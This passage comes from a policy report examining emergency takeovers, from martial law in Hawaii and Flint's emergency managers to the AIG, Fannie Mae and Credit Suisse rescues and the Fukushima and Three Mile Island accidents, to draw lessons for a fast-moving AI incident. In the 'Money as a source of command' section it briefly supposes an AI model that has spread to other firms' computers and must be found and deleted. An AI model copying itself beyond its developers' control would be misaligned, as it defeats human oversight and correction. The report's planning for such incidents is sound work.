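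Army rule in Hawaii loosened unevenly. The army let places of amusement reopen on December 24, 1941, and bars sell liquor on February 4, 1942. In late January it allowed the courts to hear some civil cases "as agents of the Military Governor", though still without juries. The American victory at Midway in June made a full invasion very unlikely. Yet in August military police arrested Harry White, a Honolulu stockbroker, for embezzling another civilian's stock. A provost court refused him a jury and extra time to prepare, convicted him five days after his arrest, and sentenced him to five years in prison, later reduced to four.

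In March 1943 the civil courts regained most of their jurisdiction, but not over prosecutions for breaking military orders. The army also reserved the right to take back any power it had returned. In February 1944 Lloyd Duncan, a civilian shipfitter, fought with two Marine sentries at the Navy Yard. Assault was a crime under territorial law, but it also broke a military order, so a provost court tried him and sentenced him to six months' hard labour.

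The army argued that martial law should continue because Hawaii remained in a theatre of war. Its commanders testified that commando raids or submarine attacks were still possible. That was probably true, but it hardly explains why a civilian charged with embezzlement could not have a jury. Justice Frank Murphy reviewed the army's other reasons in his concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946): civil courts were slow, jury service might take war workers from their jobs, and a commander should not depend on other people to enforce his orders. These arguments would have applied just as well in any year of the war. Congress had largely answered the last one in March 1942 by giving federal courts the power to punish breaches of military orders, but the army did not use those courts.

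The government also claimed to need the military tribunals as protection against Japanese Americans, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Duncan v. Kahanamoku*. About a third of Hawaii's civilians were of Japanese descent, and the government argued that mixed juries could cause trouble. Justice Murphy pointed out that there was no recorded act of sabotage or espionage by people of Japanese descent in Hawaii. Because the suspicion was based on ancestry, it could also have been used to justify keeping the tribunals indefinitely.

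Objecting to military rule was risky. In August 1943 the army forbade judges to accept habeas corpus petitions and threatened to try violators in a military tribunal. When the commanding general refused to produce two detainees, a federal judge fined him $5,000 for contempt, but the judge later cut the fine to $100 and Roosevelt pardoned the general. White and Duncan filed petitions in the spring of 1944. The district court found that only military orders had stopped the civil courts from working, and ordered both men released. An appeals court reversed the decision.

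Roosevelt ended martial law on October 24, 1944. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for White and Duncan on February 25, 1946. It held that "martial law" in the Organic Act let the army defend the islands vigorously but not replace the courts with military tribunals. Justice Murphy would have found the trials unconstitutional, but the majority ruled narrowly and decided only what the statute meant. It did not rule on the suspension of habeas corpus, and it left room for a different answer in places where civil government could not function. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, who agreed with the result, noted that jury trials would have been no more dangerous than the crowded bars the army had already allowed.

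The takeover in Hawaii was at least as complete as the one in Germany, but the army handed power back, late and in stages. Outside review disappeared for more than two years, then partly returned while martial law was still in force. Time pressure was very strong in the first days, when another attack could have come within hours, too soon to wait for Congress. That pressure justified a blackout and perhaps a brief closure of the courts. According to the chief justice of Hawaii's supreme court, there was no sound reason after April 1942 to deny a jury to civilians charged under the territory's laws.

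### Flint, 2011 to 2018

Michigan's state government ordinarily checks its cities' finances through audits, reporting rules and limits on borrowing. It can also replace a city's elected leaders with an emergency manager. The Michigan Legislature's *Local Financial Stability and Choice Act* (2012) lists events that let the state treasurer open a preliminary review, such as a missed payroll, a bond default or a credit rating of BBB or below. The last item covers anything else that the treasurer, in their "sole discretion", thinks suggests financial stress, so the other items do little to limit when a review can begin. The city receives an interim report within 20 days and has 5 days to comment. A fuller review can follow, and the governor can then declare a financial emergency and appoint a manager.

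From then on, the manager acts in place of the council and the mayor or city manager. The Michigan Legislature barred those officials from using their powers except where the manager agrees in writing or the Act itself allows it. Michigan's legislators wrote the takeover into the statute, whereas in Germany and Hawaii lawyers could argue about whether the law allowed so much.

Flint came under a manager through an earlier version of Michigan's emergency manager law. In November 2011 a review team found that the city had a financial emergency and no satisfactory plan to fix it (Michigan Public, 2018), and Governor Rick Snyder appointed the first of four managers. Michigan's voters repealed the law a year later. Legislators re-enacted it about a month after that (Groden, 2016). The new Act included spending, and Michigan's constitution does not allow referendums on spending laws.

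Flint had bought treated water from Detroit for decades and planned to join a new regional pipeline. A manager, Ed Kurtz, decided that the city would use the Flint River until the pipeline was ready, and two successors kept that decision, according to Groden. The city switched in April 2014. State environmental regulators told the city not to use treatment meant to keep lead from leaching out of old pipes, Smith (2016) reports, and lead got into the supply.

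Nobody can know whether an elected council would have avoided this. The council had supported the pipeline, some local leaders celebrated the switch to the river, and a council could have received the same bad advice about treatment. But Chris Kolb, a member of the task force that Snyder appointed to investigate, thought public debate might have led somebody to ask about corrosion.

The refusal to switch Flint back to Detroit's water is much stronger evidence, because the elected council and the state-appointed emergency manager openly disagreed and the manager prevailed. In March 2015, after months of complaints about the water, the council voted 7 to 1 to return to Detroit's system. The manager, Jerry Ambrose, rejected the vote and said the city could not afford the switch, according to Bridge Michigan. The terms of a state loan that year also barred a return to Detroit's water without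 the state's approval. Governor Rick Snyder approved the return in October, seven months after the council's vote.

Outside review was weak because the managers running the city and the environmental regulators overseeing its water both ultimately answered to the governor. Michigan Public (2016) reports that the task force held the regulators primarily responsible, but also found that managers, not elected officials, had chosen the river. One task force member, the former Republican legislator Ken Sikkema, told Michigan Public (2016) that a manager has "virtually dictatorial control over a city".

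The Act provides several ways out, and nearly all of them depend on the governor:

- A manager who thinks the emergency is over must tell the governor. The Michigan Legislature let a governor who disagrees keep the manager or appoint another.
- A governor who agrees can release the city once it has a two-year budget and sustainable finances, or can first appoint a transition board. The Michigan Legislature gave such boards a veto over budgets and union contracts, and their members serve at the governor's pleasure.
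- If the finances are still not sustainable, the Michigan Legislature allowed the governor to appoint a new manager.
- State legislators can impeach a manager, but the governor must then appoint a replacement within 30 days.
- The council can remove a manager by a two-thirds vote, with the mayor's approval if the mayor has a veto. It can do this only after that manager has served 18 months, and must then negotiate with the treasurer or enter mediation with creditors. Before then it can only petition the governor.

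Flint's council could never use its power to remove an emergency manager, because the waiting period restarted with each new manager. Darnell Earley, who served longest without a break after the Act took effect on March 28, 2013, left after about 15 months. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5253*, proposed in 2016, would have counted the city's time under management instead. Under that rule, the council could have removed its manager from late September 2014, about six months before it voted to change the city's water. Seven of the council's nine votes would have been enough. In 2025 the Act still counted each manager's service separately.

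Snyder's administration declared the emergency over in April 2015. But the managers' orders, many of which restricted elected officials, stayed in place, and a state-appointed board could veto the council's decisions, according to Michigan Public (2015). State oversight ended only in April 2018, after more than six years, Michigan Public (2018) reports. Flint therefore fully meets the first mark and largely meets the second. On the third, control returned only after a long delay.

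There was little time pressure. A deficit grows over months, and about a year passed between the first plans to use the river and the switch, leaving ample time for a council vote and an independent check of the treatment plant. Supporters of emergency managers argue more persuasively that some cities fail for years to balance their budgets and need someone who can make unpopular decisions. They point to Detroit, whose manager took it through bankruptcy quickly. This argument may justify some takeovers, but it has little to do with a shortage of time.

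### How a takeover lasts without urgency

Urgency explains the first days of emergency rule in Hawaii and a few episodes in Germany. The rest of the emergency rule in these cases depended more on who could end it and what they had to show. The army judged whether invasion was still possible, and Michigan's governor judged whether Flint's finances were sound. Neither had to show that there was still too little time to consult anyone. Small risks also persist, because a submarine might appear at any point in a war and a poor city can always run short of money. Emergency powers that end only when the danger disappears may therefore last for years. Military trials of civilians in Hawaii would probably have ended in the first half of 1942 if they had been allowed only while the courts were unable to sit.

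Emergency rule can also create reasons to continue or expand it. The army cited its own orders as a reason to keep its courts. In Germany, dissolving the Reichstag protected Brüning's first decree, but the election that followed made a working majority much harder to find, and his government then relied even more on decrees. Neither process required a plan to seize permanent power. Brüning lost office when Hindenburg withdrew his support.

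Historians know these cases well because somebody took control, but civil authority has held in other emergencies. In the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794, farmers in western Pennsylvania took up arms against a federal tax. President Washington sent troops, but he told their commander to deliver the rebel leaders to the regular courts, saying that "the judge can not be controlled in his functions". The army had enough force to run the area, but it left the trials to judges.

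The U.S. Supreme Court cited this episode in 1946 as typical of how American troops had behaved before 1900. But the majority was choosing examples to support its ruling, and a footnote in the same opinion mentions later strikes in West Virginia, Texas and Nebraska in which military tribunals tried civilians and courts upheld the trials.

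## Case histories of financial rescues

Financial rescues are a better test of time pressure than the German or Michigan cases, because a firm facing a run can fail within days. Many financial firms borrow for short periods and invest for long ones. AIG took cash that its trading partners could demand back within a few days and put it into mortgage assets with an average maturity of about five years. Such a firm cannot repay everyone at once, so anyone who suspects that others will withdraw has good reason to withdraw first. The firm then has to sell assets at a loss, which frightens the remaining lenders. Some of them lend overnight and decide each morning whether to lend again. Markets close at weekends, so officials usually try to announce a rescue before trading resumes on Monday.

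Restrictions do little to stop a run. The US Securities and Exchange Commission temporarily banned short selling (betting on falling prices) of financial stocks in September 2008, but a ban cannot supply cash to a firm that has run out of it.

### AIG, 2008 to 2012

AIG had insured banks against losses on mortgage-related debt, and it had to hand over cash as security if that debt lost value or its own credit rating fell. Judge Wheeler's findings of fact in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (US Court of Federal Claims, 2015) show how little time there was to respond when AIG ran short of cash. In July 2008 AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked whether the company could borrow from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York if necessary, but did not mention a serious cash shortage. The bank's president, Timothy Geithner, thought it unlikely. On Friday, September 12,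 Willumstad told Geithner that AIG urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. AIG's estimate rose to $45 billion on Sunday and at least $75 billion on Monday, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Officials expected AIG to follow on Tuesday. Most of those four days went to an unsuccessful search for private lenders.

On Tuesday afternoon Geithner gave Willumstad two hours to get the directors' approval for the $85 billion loan. The terms included the 79.9 percent stake, Willumstad's departure, and 12 percent interest, while other troubled firms paid 3.5 percent or less. Eleven of the twelve directors voted to accept. Willumstad signed a page with nothing attached, AIG faxed it at 8:44 p.m., and the final terms went out at 8:51.

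AIG urgently needed only cash, and the New York Fed began lending it that night under separate short-term notes, which kept AIG in business while lawyers wrote the permanent agreement. Over the next six days the terms became harsher. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors had approved warrants, which are options to buy shares and would have carried no votes until the government exercised them for about $30 billion. The final agreement instead provided for preferred shares that carried 79.9 percent of the votes as soon as AIG issued them, for a payment of $500,000. A lawyer for the New York Fed had written on September 17 that "avoiding a SH [shareholder] vote we don't control is a primary goal". The Board of Governors never voted on the change. The run therefore explains the loan and the two-hour deadline, but not the voting shares.

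Formally, the change of chief executive was only a condition of the loan. Treasury officials took three hours to find Edward Liddy, the retired head of another insurer, and AIG's directors appointed him two days later. The New York Fed also sent in a monitoring team, which grew to hundreds of officials and advisers, and AIG had to pay for the advisers. The team's leader testified that Geithner had told her "you are going to run it". AIG soon needed more money, including another $37.8 billion in October and a larger package in November. Each request let officials set new terms that AIG could hardly refuse.

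The clearest example of command is the New York Fed's takeover of AIG's talks with the banks it had insured. In the autumn of 2008, AIG was trying to persuade the banks to accept less than full payment. The New York Fed asked an AIG executive to "stand down" and took over. Its own brief attempt also failed, and the banks received full value and a release from any legal claims AIG might have had against them. The New York Fed, as AIG's lender, decided how to settle with the banks, and control over such decisions is the practical test of a takeover. AIG's shareholders would have gained from a discount, but the New York Fed also had to worry about whether the banks survived.

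### The Starr lawsuit

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in November 2011 and claimed more than $40 billion. In June 2015, after a 37-day trial, Judge Wheeler ruled against the government's equity stake because he read section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, the emergency lending power, as covering the loan and its interest but not the shares. He also found no federal law that let a Federal Reserve Bank take over a private company and run it.

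Yet Wheeler awarded the shareholders nothing. Without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would probably have been worthless, so in law the illegal terms had cost them nothing. He found it troubling that, by the same reasoning, a government that saves a firm from bankruptcy can impose almost any terms it likes, "knowing that it will never be ordered to pay damages".

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit vacated even the finding of illegality in May 2017, ruling that the shareholders lacked standing. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017) held that any claim over the equity belonged to AIG itself, whose board had already refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 26, 2018, nine and a half years after the loan, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

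By the time of the first ruling, AIG had repaid the loan and the government had sold all its shares. The litigation changed nothing for either side and left no binding answer on whether the Federal Reserve could take equity. It did have some value as disclosure, because the court made the New York Fed produce internal emails and a "Doomsday Book" of guidance on what it could lawfully do in a crisis. Without the trial, outsiders might never have learned how the warrants became voting shares.

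### The New York Fed's defence

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) defended the rescue in a brief to the appeals court, arguing that the AIG loan was much riskier than its other crisis lending. Firms such as Morgan Stanley borrowed overnight against securities that the lender could easily sell. AIG borrowed for two years against shares in its own subsidiaries, which would have lost much of their value if AIG failed. Private bankers had proposed the 79.9 percent stake as part of their own $75 billion loan before deciding not to lend. The bank also argued that easier terms would have given AIG's shareholders a windfall and encouraged other firms to seek public money first.

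The Federal Reserve Bank of New York argued in its brief that it had not controlled AIG. It pointed out that the voting shares went to a trust with three independent trustees, who rejected every director the Treasury proposed. A judge in a related case had accepted that the trust was independent. The bank said its monitoring team watched how AIG used the money and left decisions to AIG's managers. It also argued that Wheeler had not identified any occasion when the bank overrode AIG's board.

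The argument about risk is persuasive as a defence of the price because it explains why a lender would want a large share of any recovery, but warrants without votes would also have provided that share. The argument about control depends on a narrow legal standard. A board that knows the company cannot survive without the lender rarely needs to be overridden. The instruction to stand down went to a manager, and the board later approved the resulting deal, so the New York Fed's claim about the board may be correct even though AIG was no longer making the decision.

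On September 29, 2008, Morgan Stanley had borrowed $97.3 billion from the Federal Reserve and AIG had borrowed $55 billion. Both faced the same panic, but only AIG had to give up equity and its chief executive. Time pressure was therefore not enough by itself to put the lender in command. The type of collateral and the length of the loan seem to have mattered more.

### The 2010 amendment of section 13(3)

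In 2008 section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in an emergency. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted this lending to programmes open to a broad group of borrowers and barred its use to rescue a single failing company. The Treasury secretary must now approve each programme in advance. Title II of Dodd-Frank also created a court-approved receivership for large financial firms that fail.

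Congress also wanted to know what the Federal Reserve received in return for its loans. A 2008 law required the Federal Reserve to tell Congress within seven days about any warrants or other potential equity. The 2010 Act requires reports on interest, fees and other "items of value", as the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit notes. Congress seems to have anticipated that the Federal Reserve might take equity again, but these provisions neither authorize nor forbid it.

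The ban on single-firm loans is probably the most effective of these changes, because it removes the Federal Reserve's chance to bargain for control of one company. Requiring Treasury approval would have done little in 2008, since Treasury officials themselves chose AIG's new chief executive.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 onwards

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which both had private shareholders, buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them. In 2008 they backed roughly half of American mortgages. That July, Congress gave them a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which could appoint itself conservator if either company got into serious trouble. A conservator takes over a company to restore it to health, whereas a receiver winds it up. Under the 2008 law, the conservator gets all the powers of the company's directors, officers and shareholders.

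The agency used this power on both companies on September 6, 2008, when it was less than six weeks old. The directors consented, knowing that the agency could act without them, and the law protected them from shareholder lawsuits for consenting in good faith. The agency replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion, and later more, in return for preferred shares with a 10 percent dividend and warrants for 79.9 percent of the common stock. The agency soon let new boards and managers run the companies from day to day, but it kept the final say on major decisions.

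Congress had authorized the regulator to take over operations, much as Michigan's legislators did for cities, so nobody had to stretch the meaning of an old statute the way the New York Fed's lawyers did for AIG.

In August 2012 the agency and the Treasury replaced the 10 percent dividend with a profit sweep. Every quarter each company had to pay the Treasury nearly everything it was worth above a small reserve. The agency argued that the companies had been borrowing from the Treasury to pay the Treasury's dividends, which used up the support still available to them. Shareholders replied that the companies were becoming profitable again, and that the sweep stopped them from building the capital they needed to leave conservatorship. The agency's worry was reasonable for a company that kept losing money, but deferring the dividend would also have addressed it. There was no run in 2012, so urgency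 cannot explain the sweep.

The shareholders' case reached the Supreme Court as *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The 2008 law forbids courts to restrain the agency's actions as conservator, and the justices held that the sweep fell within the agency's powers. A conservator usually has to serve the company, but the law also let the agency act in its own interests and, by extension, the public's. The court ruled that the president must be free to dismiss the agency's director, but this did not undo the sweep. In a separate case in 2023, a jury found that the agency had breached an implied duty of good faith and awarded shareholders about $612 million.

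From 2019 the Treasury let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac keep more of their profits, while its own claim on them grew. Both companies were still in conservatorship in late 2025, 17 years after it began. The 2008 law sets no end date for conservatorship.

### Credit Suisse, 2023

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, suffered a run in mid-March 2023. On Thursday, March 16, the Swiss cabinet, the Federal Council, issued an emergency ordinance that allowed the central bank to lend Credit Suisse more than ordinary law permitted. On Sunday, March 19, UBS, the country's largest bank, agreed to buy Credit Suisse. The Federal Council amended the ordinance to let the sale go ahead without a vote by either bank's shareholders.

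That Sunday's amendment also authorised the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, to order Credit Suisse to write down its AT1 bonds, which pay higher interest because the bank may cancel them in a crisis. FINMA gave the order the same day, and investors lost about 16.5 billion Swiss francs, according to the law firm Borel & Barbey (2025). Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares, although shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders do (JURIST, *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful*, 2025). FINMA (2025) describes the order as part of a package to stabilise the bank through the merger.

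The government had thus created the power and its regulator had used it within a day, which left no time for anyone to challenge the rule first. Parliament could still check the government quickly through its six-member finance delegation, which approved the government's financial guarantees that weekend. The delegation's approval bound the state before the rest of parliament could vote, so the full lower house's vote against the guarantees in April had no legal effect.

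More than 3,000 people challenged the write-down. On October 1, 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled for the complainants in the leading case and revoked FINMA's order, which it said lacked a legal basis (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). According to Borel & Barbey, the court found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the event that would have allowed a write-down under the bond contracts had not occurred, and that neither the banking statutes nor the ordinance gave FINMA clear authority. The court did not decide whether investors would get their money back. FINMA said it would appeal, and the court suspended the remaining cases until the Federal Supreme Court decides (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025).

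The Federal Supreme Court has since sided with the government in other disputes over the rescue. It upheld the use of emergency powers (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026), though Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) notes that it read those powers broadly but with a reservation. A lower court ruled in 2025 that the banking statute did not allow the finance ministry to cancel senior managers' bonuses for good (finews.ch, *Klatsche für den Bund*, 2025). In October 2026, the Federal Supreme Court held that the ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut the bonuses (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026).

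The bond case was still pending on October 22, 2026, more than three and a half years after the order, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bonus ruling may encourage FINMA, because the judges criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. But it is a weak guide to the bond case, because the bonus dispute was about the meaning of an existing statute, while FINMA also has to defend there a rule that the government wrote on the day of the order.

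### The three rescues compared

| Rescue | Takeover of operating decisions | Outside review | Control handed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Substantial: new chief executive, voting control, talks with the banks | First ruling after almost 7 years, vacated 2 years later | Yes: loan repaid in January 2011, last shares sold in December 2012 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Complete in law, though new managers run daily business | Supreme Court ruling after almost 13 years; statute bars most court orders | Not by late 2025 |
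| Credit Suisse | Limited to the rescue: the sale, the bonds and the bonuses; UBS then ran the bank | Bond ruling after two and a half years, appeal pending | Impossible: the bank no longer exists separately |

AIG regained its independence within about four years, but the mortgage companies did not. The government's incentives explain this difference better than urgency, which was about equal in the first days of these rescues. AIG's loan had a repayment date, and the Treasury could make money by selling its AIG shares. Under the profit sweep, the Treasury received the mortgage companies' profits for as long as it left the arrangement unchanged.

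The rescuers have a strong case on the results. Wheeler ruled against the government, yet he accepted that AIG's collapse would probably have set off a catastrophic chain of failures around the world. AIG repaid everything, plus about $6.7 billion in interest and fees, and the government made a $22.7 billion profit on its AIG shares. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac drew about $191 billion from the Treasury and have paid it about $301 billion, and mortgage lending continued throughout. The Swiss government ended its guarantees in August 2023 without a loss.

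Critics can accept all of this and still object to how the rescuers behaved. A profit shows that the government got favorable terms, but not that it needed control or had a legal right to it. Much of the cost fell on investors who had no vote, while the banks that AIG had insured got all their money. The loans are much easier to defend than the terms attached to them, because the loans prevented the collapse and several of the most disputed terms came later.

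### Money as a source of command

A fast-moving AI incident would resemble a run on a financial company in some ways. Officials might have only a weekend to decide, one company's trouble could spread to many others, and officials would depend on the company's own figures. AIG's figures rose about fourfold in three days. Short-term loans gave AIG's rescuers six more days to settle terms, and a temporary stop order can give officials extra time in a similar way.

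AIG's directors were legally free to refuse the New York Fed's terms, but the firm needed the money, so the Fed did not need legal power to give them orders. A frontier AI developer whose model has spread to other firms' computers may have plenty of cash, and most of the harm may fall on other people. It could refuse a regulator's terms unless the regulator had legal power to direct it or controlled something else it wanted, such as a government contract or permission to release its next model. A regulator is therefore less likely to gain command through the terms of a loan. A legislature would probably have to grant that power openly, which would give legislators a chance to set limits beforehand.

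An $85 billion loan can stop a run on an insurer even if the lender knows little about insurance, but finding and deleting copies of an AI model takes skills that the developer's engineers have and a regulator may lack. A regulator that replaced the developer's managers could therefore still have to rely on the same engineers.

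## Case histories of industrial accidents

Industrial accidents resemble an AI incident more closely than bank runs do. In both, a private company holds the technical knowledge, the public bears much of the danger, and officials learn most of what they know from the company. Officials ended up making operating decisions in two well-documented accidents, at a Japanese nuclear plant and an American oil well, but not at Three Mile Island or after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

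### Fukushima, 2011

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The reactors had shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, and most of the cooling equipment needed electricity. Over the next four days, three reactor cores melted and hydrogen explosions wrecked three buildings.

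Japanese law gave the lead role to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), according to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). NISA was supposed to work through an emergency centre near the plant, but the earthquake had left the centre without power.

*Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies* (Japan's Cabinet Secretariat), from a separate government inquiry, describes what happened in Tokyo. Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked NISA's director-general where the plant's emergency generators were, and the director-general could not say. When the industry minister came to ask Kan to declare a nuclear emergency, the accompanying officials had brought no material on the law they wanted him to use. The declaration came more than two hours after TEPCO reported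 that it might be unable to get water into two reactors. By March 13 the industry ministry had hurriedly given a NISA post to the head of its energy conservation department, and he replaced NISA's senior officials at Kan's meetings. NISA never completed the paperwork that would have let the local centre give instructions to towns. The centre's staff kept asking about it, got no clear answer, and eventually acted as if they had the authority.

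TEPCO was not much better informed. Its chairman was abroad and its president was stranded away from Tokyo. The staff it sent to Prime Minister Kan's office had to gather news by mobile phone, and his group learned from television that the first reactor building had exploded.

At about 2 a.m. on March 12, 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan decided to visit the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. He wanted facts, and he believed he knew more about nuclear technology than the ministers he could have sent. His chief cabinet secretary warned him that he might face political criticism. Shortly after 7 a.m. he met the plant manager, Masao Yoshida. The National Diet of Japan's inquiry found that the visit took up the time of people who were trying to save the reactors, and opened a new line of communication that bypassed the nuclear regulator, NISA.

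That afternoon Yoshida was running out of fresh water for Unit 1, the first reactor to melt, and ordered his staff to switch to seawater. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* gives the sequence. The explosion at 3:36 p.m. damaged the hoses. At about 6:05 the company learned that the industry minister had issued a legal order for the injection, which began at 7:04. At 7:25 TEPCO's liaison at the prime minister's office called to say that the office had not yet approved it. TEPCO's head office assumed that the injection needed the prime minister's consent and decided to suspend it. Yoshida thought that stopping would be dangerous and kept pumping.

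Nobody in the government had ordered TEPCO to stop pumping. The only formal order was to pump, and the head office was ready to disobey that order because of what it thought the prime minister might want. The parliamentary inquiry blamed this kind of deference on a corporate mindset of "obedience to authority". An overseer's informal wishes can therefore work as commands even when they contradict the overseer's legal orders.

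Kan's office gave TEPCO technical advice throughout these days. Most of it changed little, because Yoshida had usually reached the same conclusion already. But Japan's Cabinet Secretariat lists three disagreements in which TEPCO gave the office's view more weight than Yoshida's: seawater for Unit 1, lowering the pressure in Unit 2, and fresh water for Unit 3. At Unit 1, the office's view would have prevailed if Yoshida had not quietly disobeyed. Command had begun to pass to Kan's office, although its members still described their role as advisory.

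### The withdrawal dispute and the joint headquarters

On the night of March 14, 2011, as Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi got worse, plant manager Masao Yoshida planned to send away everyone except those needed to control the reactors. Masataka Shimizu, the president of the plant's operator, TEPCO, telephoned two ministers about evacuating staff but did not clearly say that anyone would stay. The ministers concluded that TEPCO meant to abandon the plant. Prime Minister Naoto Kan summoned Shimizu at about 4 a.m. and asked whether this was true. "That's not what we're thinking," Shimizu replied. Kan then proposed a joint headquarters inside TEPCO's head office, led by himself, and Shimizu agreed. At 5:30 Kan told TEPCO's executives that "evacuation is not an option".

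Kan's defenders say that he prevented a withdrawal that could have left several reactors out of control. Some evidence suggests that TEPCO was considering one. In recordings of the company's video conferences, an executive asks when "all the people" will leave, and Shimizu, TEPCO's president, mentions a "final evacuation". Officials also doubted that he would telephone ministers at night about a partial evacuation. But the same recordings show staff planning repairs for the following days, and NISA's director-general understood Shimizu to mean only some of the workers. The government inquiry could not establish that TEPCO had planned a full withdrawal, and the parliamentary inquiry found no trace of such a decision at the plant or the head office.

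Kan was right to refuse a full withdrawal, given what he knew at 3 a.m. But Shimizu's answer an hour later removed most of the reason for putting the prime minister in charge at TEPCO. The better argument for the joint headquarters is that the government badly needed information, and TEPCO's head office had a working video link to the plant. The parliamentary inquiry suggested the less drastic step of connecting TEPCO's video system to the government's.

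Kan's staff had found a legal power to instruct TEPCO to set up the headquarters, but Shimizu agreed to it, so they didn't use the power. The National Diet of Japan's inquiry therefore describes the headquarters as a body with "no legal authority". Like the AIG directors' vote, Shimizu's consent affected review, because a company that has agreed to something has no order to challenge.

The inquiry mainly criticized Kan's office for concentrating on valves and pumps, which were TEPCO's responsibility, while mishandling its own job of evacuating nearby residents. Some residents fled to places with high radiation because nobody gave them monitoring data. The inquiry wanted the operator to be responsible for the plant and the government for everyone outside it.

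*Lessons From Fukushima* compares the reports of the four major inquiries into the accident and finds that the inquiries distrusted one another but mostly identified the same basic problems. The government's reforms partly went against the inquiries' findings on command. Since October 2012, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, the system for nuclear disasters has centred information and decisions on the prime minister's office. The foreword to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), published during the COVID-19 pandemic, complained that the office again lacked "an effective command structure".

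### Three Mile Island, 1979

Before dawn on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. Officials soon stopped trusting the company, Metropolitan Edison. That afternoon the state's lieutenant governor said the company had given him and the press "conflicting information", according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Incident Chronology at TMI from NRC*.

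During the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could legally have ordered Metropolitan Edison to take particular actions, but it did not take over the plant. The company's operators restored steady cooling on the evening of the first day, before the NRC was well organised. Two days after the accident began, President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, to the site. Denton's team checked the company's plans and became the public's main source of information, while company staff continued to run the reactor.

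NRC officials in Washington made mistakes that would have mattered more if those officials had been in command. On March 30 they recommended an evacuation because of a high radiation reading, without realising that a helicopter had taken it directly above the plant's stack. They also spent a weekend worrying that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, although there was too little oxygen inside for that. Carter's commission of inquiry concluded that the company operating a plant should remain responsible for managing an accident there.

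According to the NRC, its own inquiry asked for a published policy on whether, and under what conditions, the agency would "intervene to direct recovery actions". The NRC records that its plan after the accident was to monitor and evaluate the situation, advise the plant's staff, and be able to issue orders "in an extreme case". Under a later version, in the NRC's *Incident Response Plan*, the agency verifies what the operator is doing, assesses the plant independently, and directs the operator only by order and only in "limited, rare circumstances".

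This doctrine would have helped in the seawater dispute at Fukushima. If only an order counts as direction, a plant manager can treat everything else as advice, and a court can later see who decided what. Its weakness is that the condition for invoking it, "limited, rare circumstances", could mean almost anything to a frightened official. It also requires a regulator whose staff can assess a reactor themselves, which NISA largely lacked.

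### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Since 1990, American law had required the president to direct the response to large spills. Federal officials therefore had the legal power to command from the first day, but they did not know enough about deep wells to use it.

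At first, BP's engineers in Houston designed each attempt to stop the Deepwater Horizon spill, and officials from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service, the offshore regulator, reviewed and approved it. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, traces how this arrangement changed. McCoy (2010), in *Oil Spill Commission releases two new draft staff working papers*, quotes its judgement that the government began "unprepared to provide meaningful supervision" and later developed "effective oversight capacity".

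Snow (2010), in *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well spill*, reports that the government brought in more specialists from other agencies and the oil industry once the regulator's limited knowledge became apparent. Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, led a team that included scientists from the national laboratories, which design nuclear weapons and had staff experienced in modelling extreme pressures.

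In late May BP tried to force the oil back down by pumping in heavy mud, a procedure called a top kill. According to the IADC, a drilling industry association, engineers at the national laboratories modelled the procedure using the estimate at the time of 5,000 barrels a day. Federal teams later put the flow at 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, more than ten times that estimate (MIT Sloan, 2024). The top kill failed. BP had not shared its own higher estimates, and in 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over them.

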